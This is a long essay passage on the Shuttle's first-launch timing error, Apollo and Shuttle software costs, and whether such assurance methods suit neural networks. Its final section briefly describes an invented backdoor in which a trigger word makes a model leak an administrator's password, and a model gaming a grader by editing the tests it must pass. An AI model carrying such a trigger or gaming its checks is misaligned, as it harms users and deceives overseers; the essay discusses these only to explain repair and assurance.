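On the morning of April 10, 1981, John Young and Robert Crippen sat in Columbia's cockpit, waiting to make the first Shuttle flight. The countdown resumed after a planned hold at 20 minutes before launch, and controllers switched the five computers to launch mode. In Houston, Randy Stone, the controller responsible for the computers, noticed that the backup computer could not communicate with two of the four primary ones.

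According to NASA's *40 Years Ago*, engineers first suspected the backup. They returned all five computers to their previous mode, and the problem disappeared. Stone still advised against launching, because he did not know the cause and could not rule out a recurrence in flight. When the computers went back to launch mode, the problem returned. The countdown clock stopped at nine minutes, and flight director Neil Hutchinson called off the attempt. The astronauts climbed out after nearly six hours.

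It was reasonable to suspect the backup, because the primary had run for almost 30 hours without apparent trouble. About an hour after the problem appeared, IBM's engineers began to examine dumps, which are copies of a computer's memory. These showed that a few of the primary's jobs were running one 40-millisecond cycle earlier than the others. One of the early jobs requested commands from the two devices that received the *uplink*, the radio signals from Mission Control.

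The backup treated the early requests as corrupted traffic and stopped reading data from the buses that carried them. The uplink devices shared those buses with many of the sensors used for guidance and control. There were four groups of such buses, and the backup was no longer reading two of them.

### A start time matched to the telemetry

The error had occurred about 30 hours earlier, when the first primary computer was starting up. Garman explains that its software had to set a time to begin its regular work. Programmers wanted the computer's cycles to line up with those of the telemetry system, which sent data from the whole vehicle to the ground. This alignment made the data easier to analyze afterwards, but the Shuttle could fly without it.

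The software read the time recorded in the telemetry system and calculated how the telemetry cycles lined up with the central clock. It then set the process that kept the cycle counter to start at a future time aligned with those cycles. The backup and nearly all the primary's jobs took their timing from this counter.

If a job's start time had already passed, the operating system moved it forward by whole cycles until it was in the future. Garman compares this to an alarm clock set for an hour that has gone by, which rings the next time that hour comes around. The rule was harmless for most jobs, but moving the process that kept the counter by one cycle made nearly all the processing one cycle late.

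The uplink requests were among the few jobs left off the counter, so they ran on time and appeared early compared with everything else.

By early Friday afternoon, a group of specialists had worked out most of this in a conference room near mission control. They had left the spacecraft's computers running, which let them confirm that the processing was one cycle behind the telemetry. They could not explain how the start time had come to be in the past, because the calculation would have had to take impossibly long.

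### The queue that served as a clock

On Sunday, with Columbia already in orbit, an IBM analyst realized that the start time did not have to be in the past. The computer checked this by subtracting the current time from the start time, so a wrong current time could also give a negative result.

The primary computers used the first entry in the *timer queue*, a list of the times at which jobs were due to start, as the current time. They did not read their clocks for this because four clocks never agree exactly. Suppose the software must fire a charge on the first cycle after 3:00. A computer whose clock reads 3:00.001 fires at once, but one whose clock reads 2:59.999 waits for the next cycle. The first entry in the queue was identical in every computer, and because hundreds of jobs started every second, it was always only slightly in the future.

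When the first computer started up, its job queue should have been empty. The software checked for the pattern that filled an empty queue. If it found the pattern, it used the computer's own clock, since no other computer was running yet and there was no other clock to match.

After the Enterprise landing tests, a change to the software that set up the data buses undermined this check. Programmers made the change partly to give crews more control over how the computers were configured. The new routine ran before the start-time calculation and included a 50-millisecond delay, which put an entry in the timer queue. The calculation then used that entry as the current time. The value was slightly too late, but not by enough to cause trouble.

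The same routine also ran when a crew reconfigured the system. The work after the delay could then coincide with critical flight-control processing and briefly overload the computer. Programmers fixed this by increasing the delay to 80 milliseconds, but the longer delay also made the error in the current time large enough to matter. IBM's managers told Spector and Gifford that the two changes dated from 1978 and 1979. Garman dates each about a year later.

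In the example below, the two delays and the 40-millisecond cycle are real, but the start time is made up. The example also assumes that the software reads the queue as soon as the delay begins.

| | With a 50 ms delay | With an 80 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Actual time | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Calculated start time | 70 ms | 70 ms |
| "Current time" from the queue | 50 ms | 80 ms |
| Start time minus "current time" | +20 ms | −10 ms |
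| When the process starts | 70 ms | 110 ms, one cycle late |

With the longer delay, the start time is still 70 milliseconds away, but the operating system treats it as 10 milliseconds past and adds a cycle. The count then runs late from the beginning:

```
Actual time (ms)       70   110   150   190   230   270
Correct cycle           1     2     3     4     5     6
Cycle after the error   -     1     2     3     4     5
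```

Suppose an uplink request is due on cycle 5. Its timing does not depend on the counter, so it goes out at 230 milliseconds. The backup's schedule, which is based on the counter, puts the request at 270, so the backup receives an unexpected request at 230 and nothing at 270.

IBM found that the longer delay had opened a window of 15 milliseconds in every second. The error occurred if the first computer started up in that window, a chance of 15 in 1,000, or about 1 in 67. The example gives the same figure if start times are spread evenly over one second and the earliest is 65 milliseconds away. A delay of 50 milliseconds then always ends before the start time, but a delay of 80 ends too late for start times between 65 and 80.

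### Why testing missed the error

To see the error, testers had to start the first computer from scratch, on equipment that reproduced the telemetry timing accurately. They then had to turn on the backup or compare the computer's cycles with the telemetry. Even then, the error would appear in only 1 of 67 startups.

Most simulations began from a saved point because starting from scratch took too long. IBM's Tony Macina said the error appeared only with real telemetry hardware, which the Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory had. But simulations there usually began from saved points too, and at IBM, testing the primary and the backup together tied up all the scarce test equipment. The increase in the delay also came late, after much of the testing of this code was over.

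After the flight, the laboratory set aside eight hours to turn computers on and off, and the error appeared on the 75th run. With a 1 in 67 chance of the error on each startup, the chance of seeing it within 75 runs is about 68 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would take about 200 runs, or about 21 hours if the first 75 took the full eight hours. Testing before the flight had run to tens of thousands of hours, but until April 10 nobody had a reason to repeat a startup 200 times.

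Garman believes that the error occurred in one of the laboratories about four months before the flight. Engineers who saw something odd there would have been tempted to try again, and the second run would almost certainly have worked. They could then have blamed the first result on the laboratory's equipment, or on a fault that another change had since corrected. But a normal second run was very weak evidence for either explanation, because a real error with these odds would also fail to recur 66 times out of 67.

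Another clue was on the spacecraft itself, where the computer's output had not lined up with the telemetry in any cycle since startup. Nobody noticed because the ground systems did not need the two to be aligned. If someone had compared them at startup, engineers could have restarted the computer more than a day before the planned launch.

### Restarting the computers and launching

During Friday's countdown, someone suggested fully restarting the primary system, which would probably have solved the problem. Engineers did not consider this safe with the vehicle fueled, because the ground launch equipment relied on those computers to manage the vehicle on the pad. They also wanted an explanation before launching, since a restart might have solved the problem only temporarily. They restarted the computers that night, and the timing was correct.

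According to NASA's account, engineers found the timing problem within a day and easily fixed it by updating the software. However, the IBM team says NASA flew without changing the software, and Garman also describes only a restart. Their version is more reliable because both were involved in the investigation. The IBM team says the full explanation came on Sunday morning, while Garman puts it about eight hours after the launch, which would be mid-afternoon.

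NASA could launch on April 12 because engineers knew the error could occur only when the first computer started up. After that, the system kept whatever timing it had, even if the crew reconfigured the computers. Engineers could check the timing by turning on the backup, and if the timing was right before launch, this error could not appear in flight.

The argument depended on showing that the cycles had been wrong since startup. If they had instead slipped during the countdown, they could also have slipped during ascent. The missing telemetry alignment showed that the timing had never been right.

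IBM's managers say that the 1-in-67 figure also helped to persuade NASA. The figure probably came later, because it depends on the bus routine's delay, and nobody had yet connected the delay with the problem. In his list of what the engineers knew before launch, Garman says only that the chance was low. The decision did not require an exact figure, since the engineers could check the result of the restart directly.

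A more serious worry is that the engineers were relying on their understanding of an operating system that had just surprised them. But they had confirmed the most important part of that understanding on the spacecraft's own computers, and the worst result of this error was a backup that would not synchronize. Garman says the error was not critical to flight. That is fair for the primary, which worked normally throughout, but with the error present, the crew would have had a backup that was ignoring two of its four main groups of buses. If the Shuttle had had no backup, it could have flown with the error, and perhaps only the people analyzing the telemetry would have noticed.

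### Garman's argument about change

Garman argued that no analysis tool of the day could have connected a constant in a bus routine with the start time of the first computer. He considered it naive to blame a programmer. He also doubted that a better method would solve the problem, because the methods academics recommended assumed that engineers could finish the requirements before the design and the design before the code. On the Shuttle, all three kept changing. He wrote that the first Shuttle would still be on the ground if NASA had insisted on that order.

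Garman asked researchers for ways to modify software reliably without spending much time or money. He did not ask for perfect reliability, because projects would always give some of it up to save time and money. Twenty-five years later, in *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, he still blamed "change" for the delay.

The history of the error supports much of this. Both changes were sensible, and the second corrected a real fault. Under IBM's later practice of testing each change and the code around it, testers would have examined the bus routine, which worked, but would have had no reason to look at the start-time calculation, which nobody had changed.

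But Garman's account also suggests a simpler way to find the error. The harm occurred in 1 startup out of 67, but after the first change, the assumption that the queue was empty when the first computer started was false every time. A check that recorded an error whenever the first computer found an entry in its queue would have exposed the mistake on the first startup from scratch, perhaps three years before the flight. The check would have needed another way to tell that no other computer was running, because the software used the empty queue to determine that. Orr similarly advises later designers to record an error whenever the code meets an unexpected value, and to review that record after every test.

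IBM did write down some of its assumptions. A job could be interrupted while it was updating a value that a more urgent job also used. If this happened at slightly different points in two computers, the urgent job could read the old value in one and the new value in the other, and the computers might fall out of step. Locking every shared value would have used too much memory and processing time, so IBM's programmers locked only the values that needed it. For each of the others, they wrote an "alibi" in the code explaining why it was safe to leave unlocked. There were thousands of alibis, and the programmers had to reconsider them with each design change.

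An alibi beside the start-time calculation might have recorded that nothing else could be in the queue, but it would have helped only if the programmer changing the bus routine had known to look for it. IBM's Jack Clemons, who described the alibis, warned that a local change could affect the whole system in ways the programmer might not understand. Discussing the lock-up of September 1981, he said that certain combinations of requirements were very hard even to identify, let alone test, and required other kinds of analysis (quoted in Ladkin 1999).

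*Model checking*, which became common later, is one such analysis. Engineers describe a system in a formal model, and a program searches every state the model can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. The search finds rare cases as easily as common ones, so the odds of 1 in 67 would not have mattered. It would probably have found this error if the model had included the timer queue, the bus routine's delay and the telemetry timing, along with a rule that the process must start on the cycle that matched the telemetry. If the engineers had left out the bus routine because it seemed unrelated, the search would have found nothing wrong.

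A fair trial would need the 1981 version of the software. The website Virtual AGC reports that private individuals may have complete copies of the primary and backup programs, but these are very late versions, and IBM had presumably corrected the error long before then.

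## What the rigor cost

The Apollo software cost about $45 million up to the first landing. In the early 1990s, NASA was spending about $100 million a year on software for the Shuttle. Both totals include much work that any flight software would have needed, so they are upper limits on what the extra rigor cost.

### Apollo's accounts

Rankin (1972), in *A Model of the Cost of Software Development*, used the laboratory's accounts to show that spending on software began in January 1962 and had reached about $57 million by January 1971. This covered deriving the equations, building the simulators, writing and testing the programs, and supporting flights. Rankin left out the Apollo computer's operating system because the hardware group had produced it, so the total presumably excludes the Executive and the Waitlist. Until the first landing, roughly a third of the laboratory's Apollo spending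 went to software.

Computers were the largest expense, at 45 percent of the software cost up to the landing. For 18 months in 1968 and 1969, two large IBM machines ran 24 hours a day. Analysis, coding and testing each accounted for about 15 percent, excluding computer time, and management and documentation made up the other 10 percent.

The staffing figures are less certain. Universe Today's *The Story of the Apollo Guidance Computer, Part 3* gives 350 people working on software and 1,400 person-years before the first landing. I-Connect007's figure of 1,700 people also includes hardware. Dividing $45 million by 1,400 gives about $32,000 per person-year, or $18,000 without the computers. In 2024 prices, that is about $290,000 or $160,000. The Shuttle's outside reviewers cost about $300,000 each per year on the same basis, so 1,400 is believable, but this check is too rough to rule out an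 error of a third.

The laboratory also hired many subcontractors, who worked on almost everything except direct administration. Johnson and Giller explain that this let the laboratory handle peaks in its workload without hiring permanent staff and later dismissing them.

### Paying again for old code

Rankin fitted a formula to the accounts that separates the cost of new code from the cost of testing old code again. Each new or changed word of program cost $39.08 for analysis and $48.92 for coding. Every word in a released program, new or old, cost $13.43 for testing. Each dollar spent on these three activities brought another $1.32 for computers, documentation and management. So the cost per word was

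new word: (39.08 + 48.92 + 13.43) × 2.32 ≈ $235

old word: 13.43 × 2.32 ≈ $31

At these rates, re-releasing a full 38,912-word program unchanged would have cost about $1.2 million. Rankin doubted that the exact figures would apply to any other project.

The spending after Apollo 11 shows how expensive small changes could be. Up to the landing, the laboratory released about 158,000 new or changed words, at an average of $285 each. Over the next year and a half, it spent another $12 million but released only about 3,700 more, at an average of $3,200 each. Most of the money went on testing nearly unchanged programs and supporting missions that were further apart.

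### What the Shuttle figures cover

The National Research Council's figure of $100 million a year covered all development and assurance of the flight software. About $60 million went to the development contractors and $24 million to the Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory. These two sums exclude the main-engine software, data preparation for each mission, and other support contractors, which probably account for most of the rest. The outside review that NASA tried to cancel cost $3.2 million.

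Fishman's 1996 figures of 260 people and $35 million a year cover the group that maintained the primary software, but not the backup software or NASA's integration laboratory.

The table adjusts these sums for inflation using the US consumer price index. The adjustment is crude because the price of computing fell while most other prices rose.

| Spending | Period | At the time | In 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
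| Apollo software, to the first landing | 1962 to July 1969 | $45 million | $405 million |
| Apollo software, to January 1971 | 1962 to January 1971 | $57 million | $515 million |
| Shuttle software, all development and assurance | Each year, early 1990s | $100 million | $225 million |
| Shuttle development contractors | Each year, early 1990s | $60 million | $135 million |
| Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory | Each year, early 1990s | $24 million | $54 million |
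| Outside verification of the Shuttle software | Each year, early 1990s | $3.2 million | $7 million |
| Primary software group | Each year, 1996 | $35 million | $70 million |

The table treats the Apollo costs as 1968 dollars, as Rankin suggests, and the figures from the early 1990s as 1992 dollars.

### The price of a line

Fishman writes that the primary software group was among the most expensive in the country per line of code. It cost $35 million a year for 420,000 lines, or $83 a line. The annual cost was about $200 a line when everything NASA paid for and the backup's 90,000 lines are included.

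Most of those lines did not change from year to year, so the cost per changed line is more informative. The National Research Council lists 14 updates between 1983 and 1991, which changed 151,800 lines in total, or about 16,900 a year. The two largest updates, in 1990 and 1991, averaged 30,000 lines.

| Unit | Calculation | At the time | In 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo word, new or changed, before the landing | $45 million / 158,000 | $285 | $2,600 |
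| Apollo word, new or changed, after the landing | $12 million / 3,700 | $3,200 | $29,000 |
| Shuttle line, changed, at the average rate for 1983–1991 | $100 million / 16,900 | $5,900 | $13,000 |
| Shuttle line, changed, at the rate for 1990–1991 | $100 million / 30,000 | $3,300 | $7,500 |

The Shuttle figures are based on the assumption that NASA spent $100 million in each year, although that total dates from the early 1990s. They also include the whole budget in the cost of changed lines of code. NASA would have needed much of the money even in a year with no changes, to test mission data, train crews and keep the laboratories running.

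An Apollo word usually held one instruction or one piece of data, while a line in the Shuttle's high-level language could produce several instructions. Apollo's cost for the same amount of work was therefore probably even higher than the table suggests.

### How much of the money bought checking

On Apollo, testing accounted for about 30 percent of the cost if a third of the computer time is assigned to it, as Rankin suggests.

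For the Shuttle, IBM had 100 developers and 80 verifiers. If verification took the same share of the contractors' $60 million as of those 180 people, it cost roughly $27 million. Adding the integration laboratory and the outside review brings the total to $54 million, or about half the budget. This excludes the developers' own inspections and unit tests. The share was probably higher than Apollo's mainly because the Shuttle program was older and had less new code in each release.

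Neither project shows what a less careful version would have cost. IBM's managers told Spector and Gifford that inspecting designs and code strictly from the start would have been more cost-effective. Fishman argues that the shuttle software group's most important habits, such as finishing the design before coding and keeping full records, are not expensive.

The staffing figures partly support this view. The group had about 280 people in 1984, including 100 in support, and 260 in 1996. Fishman says the group had cut its error rate by 90 percent in the ten years before his article. If so, the improvement did not require a larger staff. But the group also had better test equipment by then, and much of its code had been through years of testing and flight, so better methods may not explain the whole improvement.

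Specifying and testing the Shuttle flight software took a lot of work. Its specifications filled 30 volumes and 40,000 pages, about one page for every ten lines of code. The GPS change had a page for every two and a half lines. When IBM added the ability to rendezvous with a satellite, it needed 70 new test cases. A typical case took one person about two weeks to build, so these tests would have taken nearly three person-years to prepare.

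### Waiting for tests and releases

A Shuttle update could take 28 months, and preparing the data for a single flight took another 20 weeks. In May 1983, IBM was working on four missions and a set of new capabilities at once, and it expected to have as many as ten such projects running by 1985. The managers said better tools would have let them reduce their staff if the number of missions had not kept growing.

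NASA could make urgent corrections faster. In 1984, it delayed Discovery by only two days to patch the separation commands. The long schedule mainly affected improvements, which had to wait for a release and then go through all its tests.

Test machines were another bottleneck. Orr had to spread an 18-hour test over six or seven weekends. The test was a calibration of the Shuttle's inertial measurement units, which sensed the vehicle's motion. On the vehicle, the calibration took only 6 hours, so each hour of real operation took about a week of calendar time to test.

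Limited test capacity most affected tests involving several computers. IBM could run only one three-computer test at a time until the fleet changed to the new flight computers in 1991, and six at once afterward. This made it much easier to test the operating system and the interaction between the primary and the backup, where the timing error of April 1981 had occurred. On Apollo, the laboratory spent nearly half its software money on computing but still lacked the time to retest a corrected SERVICER for Apollo 13.

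Slow and expensive testing made both teams reluctant to change working software. This was often sensible, since a change could introduce a worse error than the one it removed. But it also preserved known weaknesses, such as Apollo's fixed guidance cycle, and old design choices that no longer had a reason, such as the single-precision variables behind the Endeavour rendezvous failure. Ted Keller accepted that the Shuttle process stifled creativity, and wanted programmers to use their creativity to improve the process instead of the code.

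### The conditions that made it affordable

Fishman notes that the Shuttle group had one product, which flew one kind of spacecraft, and one well-informed customer. Competitors could not take that customer by adding features sooner. The group's budget was also a small part of NASA's spending.

The group also needed experienced staff. The programming language and the modified computers were both unusual, and the National Research Council found that new employees took a long time to become expert. Some people stayed for decades. Apollo's programmers worked to a shorter schedule, but the man who had written the abort monitor was still there in 1971 to work around the faulty switch on Apollo 14.

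Employers may not pay to prevent software errors even when those errors are expensive. Quinn Larson left the Shuttle group after seven years to automate the saws that cut silicon wafers at the chip maker Micron. A mistake in his program could destroy valuable wafers, but he told Fishman that there were no meetings or records and that the engineers mostly wanted the software quickly. He returned to the Shuttle group within eight months.

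NASA could spread the cost of the Shuttle software over only a few flights. At the 1992 rate of eight flights a year, the annual cost of $100 million came to $12.5 million per flight, or about $28 million in 2024 prices. Spread over a thousand identical aircraft, the same annual cost would have been $100,000 per aircraft, and the price per line would have seemed much less extreme. But a larger market would not have shortened the 28-month schedule, and a company that had to release new features every few months could not have worked this way, whatever its budget.

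### Comparisons with later programs

Even NASA did not plan to repeat the whole arrangement on its next large crewed project, Space Station Freedom, the design that preceded the International Space Station. In 1993, the National Research Council wrote that the Shuttle's software would seem almost trivial in scope next to Freedom's. Several NASA centers were to write separate parts. No single contractor was responsible for combining them, and NASA had not planned any independent verification.

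Comparing costs with newer crewed spacecraft is harder. NASA buys flights on SpaceX's Dragon at fixed prices that cover the whole vehicle and its operation, so the contracts do not show what the software cost. A fair comparison would need the software budget, a list of what it covered, and the amount of code that changed each year. Rankin complained in 1972 that few organizations published such histories, despite widespread concern about the cost of software.

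## The argument that learned systems cannot be built this way

Even a company with NASA's budget might be unable to build a neural network the way IBM built the Shuttle software. A neural network computes its output by combining its inputs with a large set of numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a measured error, so people choose how the network learns but do not write what it learns. The argument that the Shuttle method cannot work for such systems has five premises:

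1. Shuttle-style assurance needs a requirement written independently of the code.
2. It needs code that people can read and trace to that requirement.
3. It needs errors with a cause that engineers can locate, a local repair, and relatives that they can search for.
4. It needs small changes whose effects engineers can bound.
5. Learned components lack all four.

If all five are true, the method does not transfer.

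Safety engineers have made similar arguments. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) cites Philip Koopman's view that machine learning breaks the *V-model* because it is probabilistic instead of rigorous. In the V-model, engineers divide the system's requirements into detailed requirements for each part, then test and combine the parts, checking each level against its own requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but they do not know this about a learned component. They consider it intractable to "align" opaque systems, meaning to make them behave as people intend.

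Critics can answer that the Shuttle did without one of the four things, or that learned components have more of one of them than premise 5 allows.

### A requirement independent of the code

*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a prototype network that detects cooling faults in electric motors. Engineers can easily require it to report a fault, but they cannot list every pattern of sensor readings that indicates one, so the network has to learn the rest from training examples.

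Suppose engineers recorded all the faulty motors in summer and all the healthy ones in winter. The network could learn to report a fault whenever the air is warm, and it would pass any test that used the same recordings. The recordings would be both the requirement and the source of the program, so checking the program against them could not expose the mistake. MIT's simulators had the same weakness when they contained the wrong engine delay.

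As a remedy, the paper proposes that engineers write down what they believe causes what before they collect data. In this example, they would note that warm air and a cooling fault both heat the motor, so they would ask for recordings of healthy motors on hot days. This would restore some independence, but the paper describes specifying training data as an open challenge.

The Shuttle's requirements had gaps too, and the mistaken requirement for single precision caused Endeavour's rendezvous failure. Shaw argues that real specifications are generally incomplete and keep changing. She retells Nancy Leveson's example of a computer that controlled a chemical reactor and was required to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The system's engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the term meant settings such as the position of a valve. A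 fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, so the program left it open and the reactor overheated.

Shaw would replace the ideal of a complete specification with a set of "credentials", each recording a property, its value, how far to trust that value and where it came from. Engineers can use a credential to specify that a response must arrive within 10 milliseconds 90 percent of the time, so credentials suit components they can describe only statistically.

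Premise 1 therefore requires more than the Shuttle had. The Shuttle's incomplete requirements were still useful, because engineers could compare the code with them and argue about whether they were right. Engineers can also write a requirement for a network with a narrow task, such as a maximum error for one that locates a runway. Writing one for a general assistant that writes programs and answers letters is much harder. Bloomfield and Rushby say that correctness for such an assistant is hard to specify or check, and that people tend to judge it on a "know it when I see it" basis.

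### Code that people can read

Reading code was one of IBM's best ways of finding errors, but people can read very little of an ordinary neural network. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to change this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

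One task was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that had opened it. The researchers isolated the part of the model that does this, a *circuit* of 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer detects a quotation mark and identifies its type. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The models could still do their tasks when the researchers froze everything outside such circuits at its average value, but performance fell sharply when they disabled the circuits themselves.

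They also found a latent error by reading another circuit, which estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0. Two opening brackets in 40 symbols average 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. A long nested list can therefore look shallower than a short flat one. The researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

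For tasks like these, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues chose three apparently simple circuits to read by hand, and each took about a day. At nine connections a day, one person working every day would need about 3,000 years to read ten million nonzero weights. The researchers could not yet scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they doubt that such inefficient models will ever match the most capable ones.

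Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated the interpretation of individual weights. Their program set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25 percent.

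| Model | Nonzero weights explained on the text used to write the rules | Explained reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of the story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Even in the best case, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not everything it does. The drop from 12 percent to 0.4 percent for Pythia shows how easily a plausible explanation can be wrong.

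Researchers can also study ordinary models with *attribution graphs*, which trace how internal features influence one another as the model produces an answer. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), most of these graphs have too many nodes to interpret by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do the labeling. Automation lets researchers interpret more graphs, but it also adds a second opaque system to check. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that errors can spread through such tools and that people may trust the results too readily. They report that attempts to understand models completely still succeed mainly in small, controlled settings.

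The Shuttle's code was readable, but nobody who read it before the first launch attempt noticed the timing error. Once the error appeared, engineers could explain it well enough to launch two days later. Engineers can seldom explain a neural network's failure so completely, so premise 2 holds for nearly all learned systems in use.

### Locating and repairing an error

*Knowledge editing* is the closest counterpart to correcting a line of code. Barez and colleagues illustrate an editing method from 2022, ROME, with an invented case in which a hidden trigger word makes a model reveal an administrator's password. The repair has four steps:

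1. Run the model with the trigger and record the values inside each layer.
2. Add noise to the input, so that the model no longer produces the password.
3. Put the recorded values back one layer at a time. The layer that does most to bring the password back is treated as the place where the model stores the link.
4. Change that layer's weights so that the trigger leads to a harmless ending.

Such an edit often affects more than its target, although it resembles locating a cause and making a local repair. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested single ROME edits on an 8-billion-weight version of the Llama model. The score on material that the edits should not have affected fell from 56.7 to 23.4. The score for applying the new knowledge to related questions rose only from 7.1 to 17.4, so the edits mostly failed to carry over to those questions.

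A single ROME edit can make a model useless. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), earlier researchers traced some of these collapses to edits whose subject was a single word or word fragment at the start of the prompt. In a case like this, the change to the weights was about a thousand times outside its normal range. Engineers could screen for that condition, much as IBM searched for errors similar to a known one. But the error was in the editing method, which people can read, and diagnosing it does not explain the knowledge stored in the model.

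Barez and colleagues report that two newer methods, AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, have largely reduced the side effects. A third, PISCES, finds internal features associated with a dangerous subject and alters the weights that produce them. It reduced accuracy on that subject nearly to the level of guessing while preserving general ability. But *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* found that every method it tested performed worse over a long series of edits. The Shuttle's engineers corrected thousands of errors in one program, so a method that works well for only a few edits would not be enough.

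Finding related defects is harder still. IBM's programmers could search for every place that used the same faulty calculation, and even they missed an error of a kind they were looking for. With a network, engineers can collect inputs that resemble one that failed, such as more photographs of wet runways at dusk, but how similar two photographs look to people may not show whether they fail for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby write that large language models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects", which would make a search for related ones practically endless.

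Premise 3 is therefore partly out of date for single facts and well-defined subjects, where some diagnosis and repair is now possible. It still holds for most other behavior.

### Bounding the effect of a change

IBM could match every difference between two versions of the Shuttle software to an approved change, but ordinary retraining can alter every weight in a neural network. A list of the altered weights would be enormous and would not show which behaviors had changed.

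Barez and colleagues describe research suggesting that safety training often suppresses a harmful behavior without removing the underlying ability. Further training on an unrelated task can then bring the behavior back. A company that retrained a model only to summarize invoices could unintentionally weaken the model's refusal to give dangerous instructions.

The harm from small edits can also accumulate. *KLOD* (2026), which proposes an editing method of that name, reviews evidence that models lose earlier edits and general ability as more edits are made. It suggests that each edit slightly shifts the probabilities of unrelated words, and its method is designed to limit those shifts during training.

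Developers of learned systems have one large advantage over IBM because they can run far more regression tests, which are repeated tests of behavior that should not have changed. IBM could not repeat all of its guidance and control tests for every flight. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies 100 edits to a 7-billion-weight model in three orders. After 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits, it tests whether earlier edits still work and whether general performance has changed. It also compares the probabilities of all possible next words in randomly chosen text, which can detect some side effects that nobody thought to look for.

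Large numbers of tests can bound the rate of failure. A million varied tests without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in a million. If people then asked it 100 million questions a day, up to about 300 failures a day would still be consistent with the tests. The bound applies only if the tests resemble real use, so it gives little protection against someone who deliberately searches for the rare inputs that make the model fail.

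Changes to the Shuttle software were not always as contained as premise 4 suggests, since some made previously harmless mistakes elsewhere in the code dangerous. The premise also matters less for a network that its developers train once and then freeze. Like a program woven into Apollo's rope memory, such a network stays the same after release. But developers must repeat nearly all of the tests for every retrained version, while IBM could concentrate on what had changed.

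### Controlling the training process

The five premises are mainly about the finished product, but much of the Shuttle method concerned the development process. People can read much of what goes into training a network because they write the programs that prepare the data, the objective that training optimizes, and often the *graders*, which score a model's answers during training.

| Shuttle practice | Counterpart in training |
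|---|---|
| Inspecting requirements | Setting testable requirements for the data's sources, quality and age |
| Keeping the history of every line | Recording which data, code and settings produced each version of the weights |
| Inspecting code | Inspecting the training objective and the graders |
| Recording the cause of every error | Logging each failure and looking for its cause in the data, objective or graders |
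| Searching for similar errors | Searching the rest of the data and the other graders for the same flaw |

Suppose a grader rewards a programming model whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the model can edit those tests. An inspector could notice this flaw before training began, without understanding the model's weights. If the inspector missed it, engineers could still follow the four steps of IBM's rule: correct the grader, find out how the flaw got into it, improve the inspection, and check every other grader for the same mistake.

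Data need as much control as code. Shaw describes how, in July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In her paraphrase, the company first explained that it had validated its code in February and had released only data since. IBM's managers had made a similar assumption about mission constants. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends written contracts between data producers and users before anyone writes the code that connects them.

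Some evidence suggests that controlling the training data can improve the resulting model. Barez and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers filtered the training data of language models with 6.9 billion weights to keep out knowledge useful for biological threats. The models remained resistant to learning this knowledge even when the researchers tried to undo the filtering by training them on 300 million words and word fragments of such material. Filtering removed a cause of the problem from the training process instead of patching the finished model. However, it was expensive because it required control of the original training. A model could also still look up the missing knowledge through a search tool.

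Some engineers believe the classical process can be adapted further. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) proposes a repeating version of the V-model that includes data at every stage and allows statistical evidence. This answers Koopman's objection only in part, because the paper deliberately separates the process from the argument that the system is safe. A team could follow every step and still lack that argument.

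IBM reasoned that a stable process would produce similar results each time, and it had years of error records for one slowly changing program. A developer that changes a model's size, data and training method all at once has much less reason to expect the next model to resemble the last. Process controls can prevent known mistakes in training, but they give much weaker grounds for predicting how many unknown mistakes remain.

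### Where the premises hold

Premises 2 and 3 describe the Shuttle method fairly, but premises 1 and 4 overstate it, because engineers worked with incomplete requirements and sometimes misjudged the effects of a change. Whether premise 5 is true depends on the system.

| System | Independent requirement | Readable product | Local diagnosis and repair | Bounded changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code around a network, including training code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
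| Network with one narrow task | Mostly | Very little | Very little | Only while frozen |
| Small weight-sparse model | For simple tasks | In part | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |
| General-purpose language model | For some tasks | Isolated parts | Some facts and subjects | Only statistically |

The argument is therefore strong for general-purpose language models, which fall well short on all four counts. For a narrow network, premise 5 is only half true, because engineers can state what the network must do and freeze it. They still cannot inspect it the way IBM inspected code, so they need another source of confidence, such as the mathematical proofs available for some small networks.

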